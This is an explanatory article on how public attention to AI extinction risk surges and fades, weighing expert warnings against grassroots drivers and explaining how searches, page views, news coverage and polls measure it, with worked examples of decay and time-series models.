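# How public attention to AI risk rises and falls, and whether experts or grassroots movements drive it

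## What public attention to AI risk means, and who might drive it

Public attention to AI risk is how much people search for, read about, report on and post about the dangers of artificial intelligence in a given period. "AI risk" can cover biased hiring software, lost jobs or the electricity that data centres use, but here it mainly means the dangers that people lose control of AI systems more capable than they are and that humanity dies out as a result.

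Public attention to AI risk comes in surges, in which it rises well above its recent level, peaks and then declines. There have been three large surges, in 2014–15, in spring 2023 and in September 2026. One explanation is that recognised experts issue warnings, news organisations report them, and public attention follows. A competing explanation is that ordinary people organise on their own initiative and push the subject into the news. Deciding between these explanations requires some care with terms, because "public interest in AI risk" can mean several things that do not rise and fall together.

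### Attention, concern, salience and mobilisation

Attention is behaviour: searches, articles, posts and views. Concern is how worried people say they are in surveys. Salience is how high people rank an issue among others when asked without suggested answers. Mobilisation is collective action, such as joining a group, giving money, marching or lobbying a representative.

An American polled in late September 2026 might say she is somewhat concerned about AI and human survival, but name the cost of living if asked for the country's biggest problem. If she has also never searched for "AI extinction" online and belongs to no campaign, she would add to the count of concerned citizens but not to measures of attention based on top priorities, searches or campaign membership.

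In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of American adults were worried that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and about half of those were "very" concerned. But few Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, a question Gallup asks every month without offering a list of answers. In July, when Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living. Less than half a percent gave an answer that fell under "advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI. That category stood at 1% in August and September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a running record of the answers. It had also reached 1% in April, long before the surge in public attention.

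Gallup began its September interviews a week before the surge took off. Its table also has no row for AI, so a few people who had AI in mind may be counted under "unemployment" or "other". But those rows are too small (1% and 4% in July) to include anything close to 73%.

The level of concern that polls find also depends on the question. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI will cause the end of the human race, and 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). In late 2024 YouGov found 36% among 1,110 adults, as MarketingProfs reported. Quinnipiac's 73% came from a question that is much easier to say yes to, whether future AI "could potentially threaten" survival, so the difference between 36% and 73% does not show that concern doubled. YouGov's own comparison over time is a better guide to change. Between 2023 and September 2026 concern rose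 from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Attention can grow faster than all this. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the X post that opened the September surge drew over 150 million views in two days. That count includes people who were frightened or amused by the post and people who scrolled past it.

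The same gaps appeared before 2026. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In various polls, around 60% of people said that loss of control over AI worried them. Yet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides. In their own survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. No mass mobilisation followed the warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and were arguing for campaigns on jobs and children instead of extinction, so they had an interest in finding that extinction talk fails. They also wrote ten months before September 2026, so their search data cannot rule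 out a later rise in attention.

### Who counts as an expert, and what "grassroots" means

The experts in this debate include AI researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Others run AI companies, like Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Still others made their names in different fields, and the physicist Stephen Hawking was the best known of these. The public has different grounds for believing each group. Researchers know how the systems work. Executives do too, but their companies sell the systems, and people like Hawking earned their reputations in other subjects.

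People can fit more than one of these types. Jacob Coxon, who wrote the September 2026 post, was a researcher at Anthropic and had worked at its rival OpenAI. When he resigned, he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He held no high office and didn't speak for an institution, but he counts as an expert here because his warning carried weight due to where he had worked.

Experts don't agree either. They often state their view as a "p(doom)", a personal probability that AI causes a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, who considers it effectively zero. Hinton has said 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree* also found that the experts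 who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned. The experts who warn in public are therefore not a random sample of the field, and any headline that begins "experts warn" reflects someone's choice of which experts to listen to.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the clearest joint warning, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters polled that July agreed with the same sentence, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates polled in 2024. The voters were endorsing a warning that experts had written,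 which doesn't show that they were demanding one.

"Grassroots" describes action by people without such standing who organise themselves. In the strict sense, an independent public movement is organised public action whose origin, money, message and decisions do not come from the experts or companies it concerns. That definition excludes astroturfing, in which an organisation runs or pays for a campaign and presents it as spontaneous. It also excludes people who only tell a pollster they are worried, however many there are, until they act together.

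### Four ways a surge can come about

To say that a group drives attention is to claim that attention would have been lower if the group had kept quiet and all else had stayed the same. The claim can be true or false depending on which of four simple causal structures holds.

| Structure | Scheme | If the experts had kept quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-led diffusion | experts → media → public | little or no surge |
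| Independent movement | movement → media → public | much the same surge |
| Common cause | experts ← event → public | much the same surge |
| Feedback | experts ⇄ public | a smaller or shorter surge |

Expert statements and public attention can also share a common cause, and this is the possibility that most easily misleads people. Suppose a company finishes a startling new model. Researchers with early access see it on Monday and say they are alarmed. Ordinary users get it on Thursday and start searching for whether AI is dangerous. The searches would follow the statements even if the statements caused none of them, because the model prompted both. The release of ChatGPT, some months before the open letters of 2023, is an obvious candidate for such a cause.

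Expert warnings and public attention can reinforce each other. Coxon's post had already found a huge audience when another expert, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios judged that this made the warning far more explosive, and the public reaction grew. The order of the posts alone doesn't show whether Hubinger would have written anything without the earlier public reaction.

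The structures also combine. Axios noted that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before warnings of extinction reached the mainstream. Those warnings may have caught on only because so many people already disliked the industry. If so, the surge needed both the warnings and the discontent, and it makes little sense to assign experts and the public separate shares of the credit.

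### Why it matters who drives attention

One reason it matters who drives attention is that this may affect how long attention lasts. If attention depends on expert statements, it should fade once the experts have spoken, since a second open letter is less newsworthy than the first. A movement with members and money can hold a march in a month when nothing else happens. If outside events drive attention, it should last as long as the events keep coming. Each of these expectations could be wrong.

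The other reason is political, because a legislator who sees a surge in attention has to guess who is behind it. Trippenbach and colleagues use political science research to argue that when an issue has low salience, elites and institutions decide policy without being bound by a popular mandate. A legislator could reasonably leave AI to expert witnesses and lobbyists, given that 1% of respondents named it in Gallup's open question. The same legislator could just as reasonably claim to speak for almost everyone in supporting independent safety standards for AI companies, which 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents favoured even if development slowed as a result.

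Critics of the extinction warnings suspect that the AI industry is behind them. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that official lists of AI risks from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 never mention the collapse of society. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of an open letter. This is good evidence that an expert text can reach the highest level of government within months. It is much weaker evidence that the warnings are an industry strategy, because a warning that suits a company can still be sincere.

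The same doubt arose in September 2026, when many observers took Hubinger's statement for a blunder or for what Axios called "fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), took the danger seriously and called senators to a briefing. In the Quinnipiac survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That distrust could weaken a warning from inside the industry, or make it look like a confession.

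### Agenda-setting

Expert-led diffusion requires some way for a statement that few people hear first-hand to get many people thinking about its subject. One possible mechanism is news coverage. Agenda-setting theory, which communication researchers have had for half a century, holds that the news media influence which subjects people think about more than what they think of them. The political scientist Bernard Cohen had already observed in 1963 that the press often fails to change opinions but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

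McCombs and Shaw (1972) tested this observation in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly chosen a candidate. They asked each voter to name the two or three main things the government should deal with, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they sorted the political coverage in nine news outlets serving the town, including local papers and the CBS and NBC evening broadcasts, into 15 categories. They then compared how much emphasis the media and the voters gave each main issue. The correlation, where +1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, was +.967 for prominent news items and +.979 for minor ones.

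Those startling numbers are less solid than they look, because the paper's tables name only five main issues, among them foreign policy and law and order, and a near-perfect correlation is much easier to get with so few points. McCombs and Shaw conceded that the correlations did not prove their theory, but they addressed two rival explanations, both similar to the structures above. The first was that voters and journalists were responding to the same events. They thought this implausible, since hardly anyone sees a presidential campaign except through the news. The second was that the media were giving the audience what it already cared about. But five of the nine outlets were national and none of the rest was based in Chapel Hill, so they found it easier to believe that the town had adjusted to the media.

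*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) argues that these replies carry over well to AI because coverage shapes opinion most for new technologies with which ordinary people have little experience. That seems right for loss of control and extinction, which no one has experienced. It is less and less true of AI in general, since people now use it at work and to plan their children's birthdays, and can be impressed or unnerved by it without reading the news. McCombs and Shaw could dismiss the idea that coverage and opinion had a common cause in 1968, but it is a real possibility for AI.

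Applying agenda-setting theory also raises two newer difficulties. McCombs's *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* describes how audiences learn what matters from the lead story, the large headline and the minutes of airtime. A post on X reaches its readers without an editor to place it, so the media step in "experts → media → public" may drop out or come last. The theory also predicts that heavy coverage makes a subject more salient, moving it up the public's list of national problems. Gallup's 1% for September 2026 is a poor test of that because the interviews began a week before Coxon's post.

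### The surges and lulls

The level around which attention moves outside surges, its baseline, has not stood still either. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, cite an analysis of 30 years of coverage in *The New York Times* that found growing worry about losing control of AI, together with growing hope for its benefits in fields such as healthcare. The main dates are these:

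- **2014–15, surge:** Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and others warn that advanced AI could endanger humanity.
- **2016–22, lull:** AI itself becomes a bigger subject, while talk of extinction stays mostly among specialists.
- **Spring 2023, surge:** more than 30,000 people sign an open letter for a pause in AI development, and the one-sentence statement on extinction follows in May.
- **Late 2023 to August 2026, lull:** in March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) takes the silence as its subject.
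- **September 2026, surge:** Coxon's resignation post of 8 September spreads worldwide.

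## How attention is measured

Public attention to AI risk surged in spring 2023 and in September 2026, but which surge was larger depends on whether researchers count searches, Wikipedia visits, news articles, social media posts or poll answers. Every source misses some people, and several don't go back as far as the first surge in 2014–15.

| Source | What it counts | Starts in | Who can get the data |
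|---|---|---|---|
| Google Trends | a term's share of Google searches | 2004 | anyone |
| Wikipedia page views | visits to an article | July 2015 | anyone |
| Nexis | newspaper and magazine articles | varies by title, often the 1980s or 1990s | subscribers |
| GDELT | online news worldwide | 2017 for keyword searches | anyone |
| Media Cloud | online news from listed outlets | late 2000s | anyone who registers |
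| X | posts, and views of each post | 2006 for posts, late 2022 for views | mostly paying customers |
| Surveys | answers to set questions | 1930s, but mostly 2023 or later for AI | anyone for totals, fewer people for individual answers |

### Google Trends

Google Trends is a free website that shows how popular a search term has been over time. It gives an index from 0 to 100 and never the number of searches. As Google explains, the company takes a sample of searches and divides those for the term by all searches in the same place and period. It then divides each share by the highest one on the graph, according to Google News Initiative, the company's programme for journalists. For a week in which k of n sampled searches are for the term:

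index = 100 × (k ÷ n) ÷ (the highest k ÷ n on the graph)

Suppose that in the busiest week of 2023, 2 in every million searches were for "AI extinction" (the figures are invented). If that was the highest share so far, the week scored 100. If the share then reaches 10 in a million in September 2026, a new graph shows 100 for that month and 20 for the 2023 peak, because 2 ÷ 10 × 100 = 20. A quiet week that used to score 10 now scores 2, and one that used to score 2 now scores 0.4, which is barely visible. The old surge looks minor and the lull looks like almost no interest, though the searches from those years haven't changed. Scores from a 2023 graph therefore can't be compared with scores from a 2026 graph, and both periods have to come from the same download.

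Because the index is a share of all searches, it also moves when people search more or less for other things. If searches for "AI risk" hold steady while all searches grow by a quarter, the index falls from 100 to 80.

Google (2025) announced an API (a way for programs to fetch data) that uses the same scale for every request. It covers only the last 1,800 days, so in December 2026 its data went back to about the start of 2022. That includes the surge of 2023 but not the one of 2014–15. Google limits access to testers whose applications it has approved.

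Searches about extinction or loss of control tend to use rare terms, for which Google Trends is least reliable. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, explain that Google draws a new sample each day, so the same request can return different numbers on different days. As a rule of thumb, if a sample holds k searches for a term, chance moves that number by about √k, which is 2% for 2,500 searches but 20% for 25. Google also shows 0 when searches fall below an undisclosed privacy threshold, and it adds random noise that can look like a spike in a rare term.

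Google changed how it collects data in 2011, 2016 and 2022, which makes comparisons over longer periods less reliable. Djorno and colleagues warn that figures from before and after January 2022 are not directly comparable, so part of any rise between the first surge and the second may come from the 2022 change.

Monthly data on AI seem to differ only modestly between downloads. Rafe, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) downloaded American data for 20 AI-related terms in April 2026 and again in August for *SignalAudit-QD*. Of 2,400 monthly values for 2014–2023, 59.6% were identical in both downloads, and the average difference was 0.686 points. But eight of the terms were at zero in at least half of the months before 2020, so matching zeros probably account for part of this agreement.

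The choice of search term also changes the curve. A term on Google Trends covers any search that contains its words, in any order and with other words added, so "AI risk" includes searches for "AI credit risk software" and "jobs at risk from AI". Google recommends choosing a "topic" where possible. A topic groups the different spellings, languages and names for one subject, which helps with comparisons between countries, but Google decides which searches belong to it.

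Trends misses people who use other search engines, ask a chatbot, or read about AI in their feeds without searching. It also works only for terms a researcher thinks of in advance. Google's separate Trending Now page lists whatever is surging, but keeps the data for only seven days. *GoogleTrendArchive* (Urman, Hannák and Baumann, 2026) preserves more than 7.6 million of these trends from 125 countries. The median trend lasted 3.3 hours. The first release ends in January 2026, eight months before Coxon's post, though the researchers planned to keep collecting.

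### The jump in searches in summer 2025

The Trends values for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high for 58 days, and fell back to their earlier trend of slow growth on 2 August.

A European consultation is one proposed explanation for the jump, but it fits the data poorly. On 6 June the European Commission's AI Office asked selected groups for their views on the rules for "high-risk AI systems" in the European Union's AI Act. A search for "high risk AI" counts towards "AI risk", and because that term is rarely searched, a modest number of people preparing replies might be enough to move the index. But the jump came a day before the consultation opened, and the consultation lasted six weeks, so it should have ended about two weeks before the drop. It also doesn't explain well why "AI safety" rose at the same time.

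Sampling noise is easier to rule out, since it goes up and down from day to day and would not raise the figures for two terms for 58 days in a row.

Automated searches are a more plausible explanation. Google's AI Mode, launched in May 2025, breaks a user's question into many searches. Assertive Media, a marketing agency, suspects that these inflate Google Trends figures, mainly because searches for "seo" (search engine optimisation) rose sharply in 2025 and 2026 after two decades of gradual change. Google says it filters them out, and the agency's evidence is little more than the timing. AI Mode also kept running after 1 August, so it could explain the drop only if Google had been counting its searches by mistake and then stopped counting them.

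Searches from outside Google are harder to rule out. Search Engine Roundtable (2025) relayed a report that ChatGPT got Google results for some queries from a company called SerpApi. Someone could also have run a script that repeatedly sent the same few queries. Google says it sometimes leaves irregular searches in Trends on purpose, because removing them would let the sender know it had noticed. A script switched on in June and off in August would produce this shape, as would a temporary change in how Google sampled or counted searches.

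A few checks could help identify the cause of the jump. People search less for work subjects at weekends, but a script usually runs at the same rate every day, so the lack of a weekend dip would suggest automated searches. These would also be more likely if nearly all of the increase came from one small region. A change in Google's counting should also have lifted unrelated terms, such as "flood risk" and "fire safety", on the same dates. If a new download no longer contains the jump, Google has probably corrected a fault. Real public interest should have left some trace in Wikipedia views or news coverage.

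The most likely explanation is an artefact, because real attention rarely stays level for two months and then disappears overnight. The cause remains unknown. Any study that uses these terms should report its results with and without those 58 days, since they could easily appear in a statistical model as an unusually persistent surge.

### Wikipedia page views

Wikipedia page views are actual counts, so a new peak doesn't lower the earlier figures. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, counts visits through browsers and its mobile app but leaves out edits. The data are free and usually appear within a day or so. They start in July 2015, according to Wikimedia, when the first surge was well under way. An older dataset goes back further, but it omits visits to the mobile site and doesn't remove bots, so joining the two would create a false change in the middle of the surge.

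Bots account for 35% of page views, according to slides by Wikimedia. Some identify themselves and are easy to remove. Wikimedia detects others by different signs, but it gave these a separate category only in April 2020, according to its *Changelog*, so earlier counts of human readers can include some of them. When a spike looks odd, Wikimedia suggests comparing mobile and desktop views. On the English Wikipedia, mobile views should at least match desktop views, so a spike with hardly any mobile views may be false traffic.

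A page view of the article on existential risk from AI is better evidence of interest than a post appearing on someone's screen, because the reader chose to open the article. Page view counts leave out people who get the same information from a chatbot or from the summary above search results.

### News archives and social media

News archives measure what journalists publish, which may differ from what the public reads. Nexis, a commercial database, has the full text of many newspapers, including some with online paywalls. Newspapers join and leave its collection, so a fair comparison over time requires tracking the share of articles that mention AI risk in a fixed set of newspapers. GDELT monitors online news worldwide, and Media Cloud, an academic project, maintains lists of outlets.

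Filtering and failed downloads can remove most of the articles a search finds. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched GDELT for English-language articles about AI from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 921,057 links. To exclude news aggregators and press releases, they kept only outlets on a Media Cloud list, which left 178,172 links. They could download 31,252 of those, because the rest were no longer available or required a subscription or registration. The decision about what counts as a news outlet removed four-fifths of the original links, and about 3% remained in the final sample.

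Social media data are harder for outsiders to get. X ended free bulk access for researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in 2024. Posts that users delete are also missing from later searches. X has shown view counts only since late 2022, so the 150 million views of Coxon's post can't be compared with any figure from 2014–15. View counts can also include repeat views by the same person. Counting how many different people post about AI risk each day would reduce the distortion from a single popular post, but it would leave out everyone who reads without posting.

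### Sorting texts into kinds of risk

After searching an archive for articles about AI, researchers still have to decide which are about extinction, jobs or biased software. Sorting by keyword takes the least work, but it is easy to get wrong. A search for "existential risk" misses an article that says AI could "wipe us out", while a search for "extinction" includes one about using AI to save rare frogs. If the keywords include "ChatGPT", the number of matching articles will jump after November 2022 whether or not journalists became more worried.

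Allaham and colleagues took 31 keywords from common phrases in *New York Times* articles about AI. They added nine more from 2,724 articles in a database of AI incidents, and these additions probably brought in more stories of things going wrong. They used the keywords only to find articles about AI and sorted the articles by risk later.

Human coders can follow meaning, but two coders won't always agree. Simple agreement between them is misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two people read 100 articles and each marks 10 as being about extinction, but only 5 of these are the same. They agree on those 5 and on 85 others, which makes 90%. If each had marked 10 at random, they would still have agreed on 82% on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, removes this agreement by chance:

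κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The coders agreed 90% of the time, but they would have agreed 82% of the time by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers commonly want about 0.8, so a curve drawn from these coders' work would be unreliable.

Language models make it possible to sort far more text, and researchers check them against human labels. Allaham and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick out articles that described effects of AI, summarise every negative effect, and assign each summary to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications. To test the last step they labelled 300 summaries themselves. They scored the model with F1, which combines precision (how many of the items that the model put in a category belong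 there) and recall (how many of the items that belong there it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The average score across the categories was 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 for human–computer interaction, which includes relying too much on AI, to 1.00 for system safety, the category closest to loss of control. The result is good overall, but the perfect score may rest on few examples in a sample of 300. The test also started from the model's own summaries. In a separate check of 50 articles, the researchers found 48 of the summaries sound.

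Even a low error rate can distort the measured trend for a rare subject. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 AI articles are about extinction, and that a model finds 90 of them but wrongly includes 2% of the other articles. It labels 288 articles as being about extinction, of which 198 are about something else. If other AI coverage then doubles while extinction coverage stays the same, the total rises by 69%, to 486. An apparent surge in extinction coverage could therefore be the result of growth in other AI coverage. Checking a new sample of articles from each period would reveal the error, but a single check at the start would not.

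The final sample had 12,385 articles that mentioned at least one negative effect. These are the shares that mentioned each of several main kinds of risk; an article could count under more than one.

| Country | Economy, society and environment | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
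| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |

System safety's share of coverage was highest in Israel, at 21.4%, and the United States, at 20.0%. The category includes unreliable systems as well as loss of control of AI, so these shares don't measure coverage of loss of control alone. Allaham and colleagues found that left-leaning American outlets wrote more about unreliability, while right-leaning ones wrote about extinction and loss of control.

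Other labels also combine different concerns. Discrimination appeared in 36.1% of the articles from right-leaning American outlets, a group of only about 460 articles, and in 24.9% of those from left-leaning outlets. In right-leaning outlets this often meant bias against conservatives, while in left-leaning ones it meant things like algorithms that refuse mortgages to applicants of colour. A category can therefore pass every test of agreement and still be too broad for a researcher's question. The study's country shares also combine almost three years of coverage, so they can't show whether warnings of extinction took up more of the news in spring 2023.

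### Survey questions

Surveys are the most common way to study public attitudes to AI. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% used surveys, while 4.4% used social media data and 3.2% used news. More than a quarter of the studies covered the United States. The reviewers were surprised that hardly any of the empirical studies dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks, so this literature offers little evidence on attitudes to losing control of AI.

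Surveys can reach people who never search or post, but they miss those who refuse to take part. Many online polls include only people who have signed up to answer questions. Survey results also depend on how much the question prompts respondents.

A prompted question names the danger. In September 2026, for example, Quinnipiac asked about AI threatening human survival. A respondent can easily say "somewhat concerned" without having thought about the subject before. Prompted questions are useful for measuring how people react to an idea, and for tracking changes if the wording stays the same.

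An unprompted question, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?", leaves people to think of the danger themselves. A woman who would have told Quinnipiac that she was very concerned about human survival might instead mention her electricity bill and the new data centre down the road. Her fear of extinction could still be real, even if it wasn't the first thing that came to mind. Researchers must also sort open answers into categories, which raises the same problems as sorting news articles.

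Gallup's "most important problem" question doesn't mention AI. Respondents have to think of it themselves and put it ahead of everything else, so few name it even when most are worried. The question has existed since the 1930s and is good at detecting when an issue becomes a national priority, but it is poor at measuring smaller changes. In a poll of 1,200 people, the 1% who named computers and technology in September 2026 would be 12 respondents, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way. If the share naming AI doubled from 0.5% to 1%, Gallup would have trouble distinguishing that from chance.

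## How fast attention fades and what remains

After a surge, attention to AI risk can return to its earlier level, called the baseline, or settle at a higher level, in which case the surge has left a lasting step. Researchers describe how fast attention fades by its half-life, the time it takes for attention above the baseline to fall by half.

Measuring any of these means subtracting the baseline first. Suppose searches for a term normally stand at 60 and peak at 100. They would stay above 50 even if all the newcomers lost interest overnight, so they would never appear to halve. Researchers therefore track the excess, which is attention minus the baseline. Persistence is the share of the excess that is left after a stated time:

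persistence = (attention now − baseline) ÷ (attention at the peak − baseline)

### Three decay curves

The simplest model is exponential decay, in which the excess shrinks by the same percentage every day. With A as the excess on day 1 and h as the half-life in days:

excess on day t = A × 2^(−(t − 1) ÷ h)

Attention would follow this curve if everyone had the same chance of losing interest each day, however long they had already followed the subject.

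Under a power law, the excess falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly:

excess on day t = A × t^(−α)

The exponent α sets how fast attention fades. A power law has no fixed half-life, because each halving takes longer than the one before. With an exponent of 0.6, the excess halves whenever the day number grows by a factor of about 3.2, so from day 1 it halves by day 3 and again by days 10, 32 and 102. A mixed audience could produce such a curve, since people who came for the spectacle leave within hours and those who stay are increasingly the ones who care. Some researchers also read the exponent as a clue to how a surge began.

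Candia and colleagues (2019), in *The universal decay of collective memory and attention*, proposed a curve with two phases. People talk about a new song or discovery, and the talk soon dies down. Meanwhile some of it passes into books, archives and other records, which lose attention much more slowly. If u is the attention that comes from conversation and v the attention that comes from records:

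du/dt = −(p + r) × u

dv/dt = r × u − q × v

Here p is the rate at which conversation dies out, r the rate at which it turns into records, and q the rate at which the records lose attention. Starting from N units of conversation and no records, total attention is:

u + v = N ÷ (p + r − q) × [(p − q) × e^(−(p + r)t) + r × e^(−qt)]

The first term in the square brackets normally falls quickly and the second slowly. Candia and colleagues fitted the curve to citations of academic papers and patents, and to the online popularity of songs, films and biographies, and it fitted better than a plain exponential. In their data, conversation lasted about 5.6 years for music and 20 to 30 years for biographies, so using the same shape for a few weeks of news about AI is a guess, though a reasonable one. Posts about a resignation would be the conversation, and the resulting podcasts, books and Wikipedia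 articles would be the records.

An invented example shows how much the choice of curve matters. Attention rises from a baseline of 10 to 100 on day 1, an excess of 90. The exponential curve has a half-life of five days, and the power law has an exponent of 0.6. In the two-phase curve, 80 points of the excess fade with a half-life of three days and the other 10 with a half-life of 100 days.

| Day | Excess, exponential | Excess, power law | Excess, two-phase |
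|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 6 | 45 | 31 | 35 |
| 21 | 6 | 14 | 9 |
| 51 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| 101 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The power-law surge fades faster at first but lasts longer than the exponential one. It loses two-thirds of its excess by day 6, so a journalist writing then would think it was the more fleeting of the two. By day 101 it still has an excess of 6, while the exponential surge has none. From day 51 on, the power law and the two-phase curve are so close that ordinary noise in search data would hide the difference.

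A slow decline is also easy to mistake for a lasting increase. Under the power law, attention on day 101 is 16, which could be a new baseline or a point in the decline back to 10. It is still above 11 on day 1,001, and by then there may well have been another surge.

### Interrupted time series

Researchers often look for a lasting step with an interrupted time series, which compares attention after an event with the course it was already on. If the event happens on day T, and D is 0 before that day and 1 from then on:

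attention on day t = a + b × t + c × D + d × (t − T) × D + error

The first two terms, a and b × t, describe the level and trend before the event. The coefficient c is the jump in level at the event, and d is the change in slope afterwards.

This model was built for changes that stay, such as a new speed limit, and a fading surge can fool it. Take the exponential surge from the example, which leaves no lasting step at all. A researcher who only compared the average level before and after the event would find a "step" of 33 with 20 days of later data, and a "step" of 7 with 100 days. Adding a term for the part that fades solves most of the problem:

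g × D × 2^(−(t − T) ÷ h)

Now g is the size of the temporary surge, h is its half-life, and c is closer to the level of attention that remains. This only works with data from long after the peak. In early December 2026, less than three months after Coxon's post, it is too soon to tell a lasting increase from a slow decline.

Attention on one day resembles attention the day before, so 100 days of data hold much less information than 100 independent measurements. Ignoring this makes the margins of error too narrow.

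Events also come in clusters, which is a harder problem. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter for a pause on 22 March. A week later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone, called in *Time* for AI development to be shut down. Hinton left Google in early May to warn about AI, and the one-sentence statement on extinction followed on 30 May. Each event after the first came while attention to the previous one was still fading, so no choice of T can cleanly separate them.

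### Searches after spring 2023

By late 2023, searches about existential risk from AI (the risk that it wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future) had fallen back towards their earlier level, according to an AI governance researcher's analysis of Google Trends data from January 2022 onwards. The analysis gives no half-life for the surge, but it shows no large, lasting increase in searches within the year.

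The researcher had collected the data to settle a different argument, about whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and surveillance. Many critics said in 2023 that it does. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called such talk a ghost story that was hijacking attention from the problems regulation should solve. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, said it "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

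Most critics stated this as a fact, without explaining how it worked. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers did explain it, in an essay in the magazine *Noema*. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a dramatic subject can draw everyone's attention. That is plausible, but it doesn't show which subjects get less attention as a result. Talk of extinction might take time from unrelated subjects such as football or the weather, and it might also get people interested in AI who then read about biased software.

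*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the critics' argument into steps. One step requires that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, and that these draw attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation for the investment and the fear is that ChatGPT caused both.

The search analysis tried to deal with that common cause. It assumed that general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in other AI topics:

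interest in AI → interest in existential risk → interest in another AI topic

interest in AI → interest in another AI topic

Holding general interest in AI constant, the researcher estimated how a rise in searches about existential risk affected searches for 14 other topics. They were four harms or fields of concern, five well-known critics and five organisations. The units are standard deviations, a measure of how much each series usually varies. A rise of 0.3 would take a topic from a middling day to one busier than about 62% of days. These are six of the 14 results, with the change in searches from the months before the surge to the months after it:

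| Topic | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Change after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI hype | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

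For ten of the 14 topics, the interval includes zero, so there may be no effect. Of the other four, two rose with interest in existential risk and two fell. The researcher treated only copyright as a possible case of distraction, and doubted even that because most searches for copyright have nothing to do with AI. But the interval for "AI ethics" is also entirely below zero, and that topic is much closer to what the critics had in mind. The estimated effect is small, though, and searches for AI ethics rose over the period.

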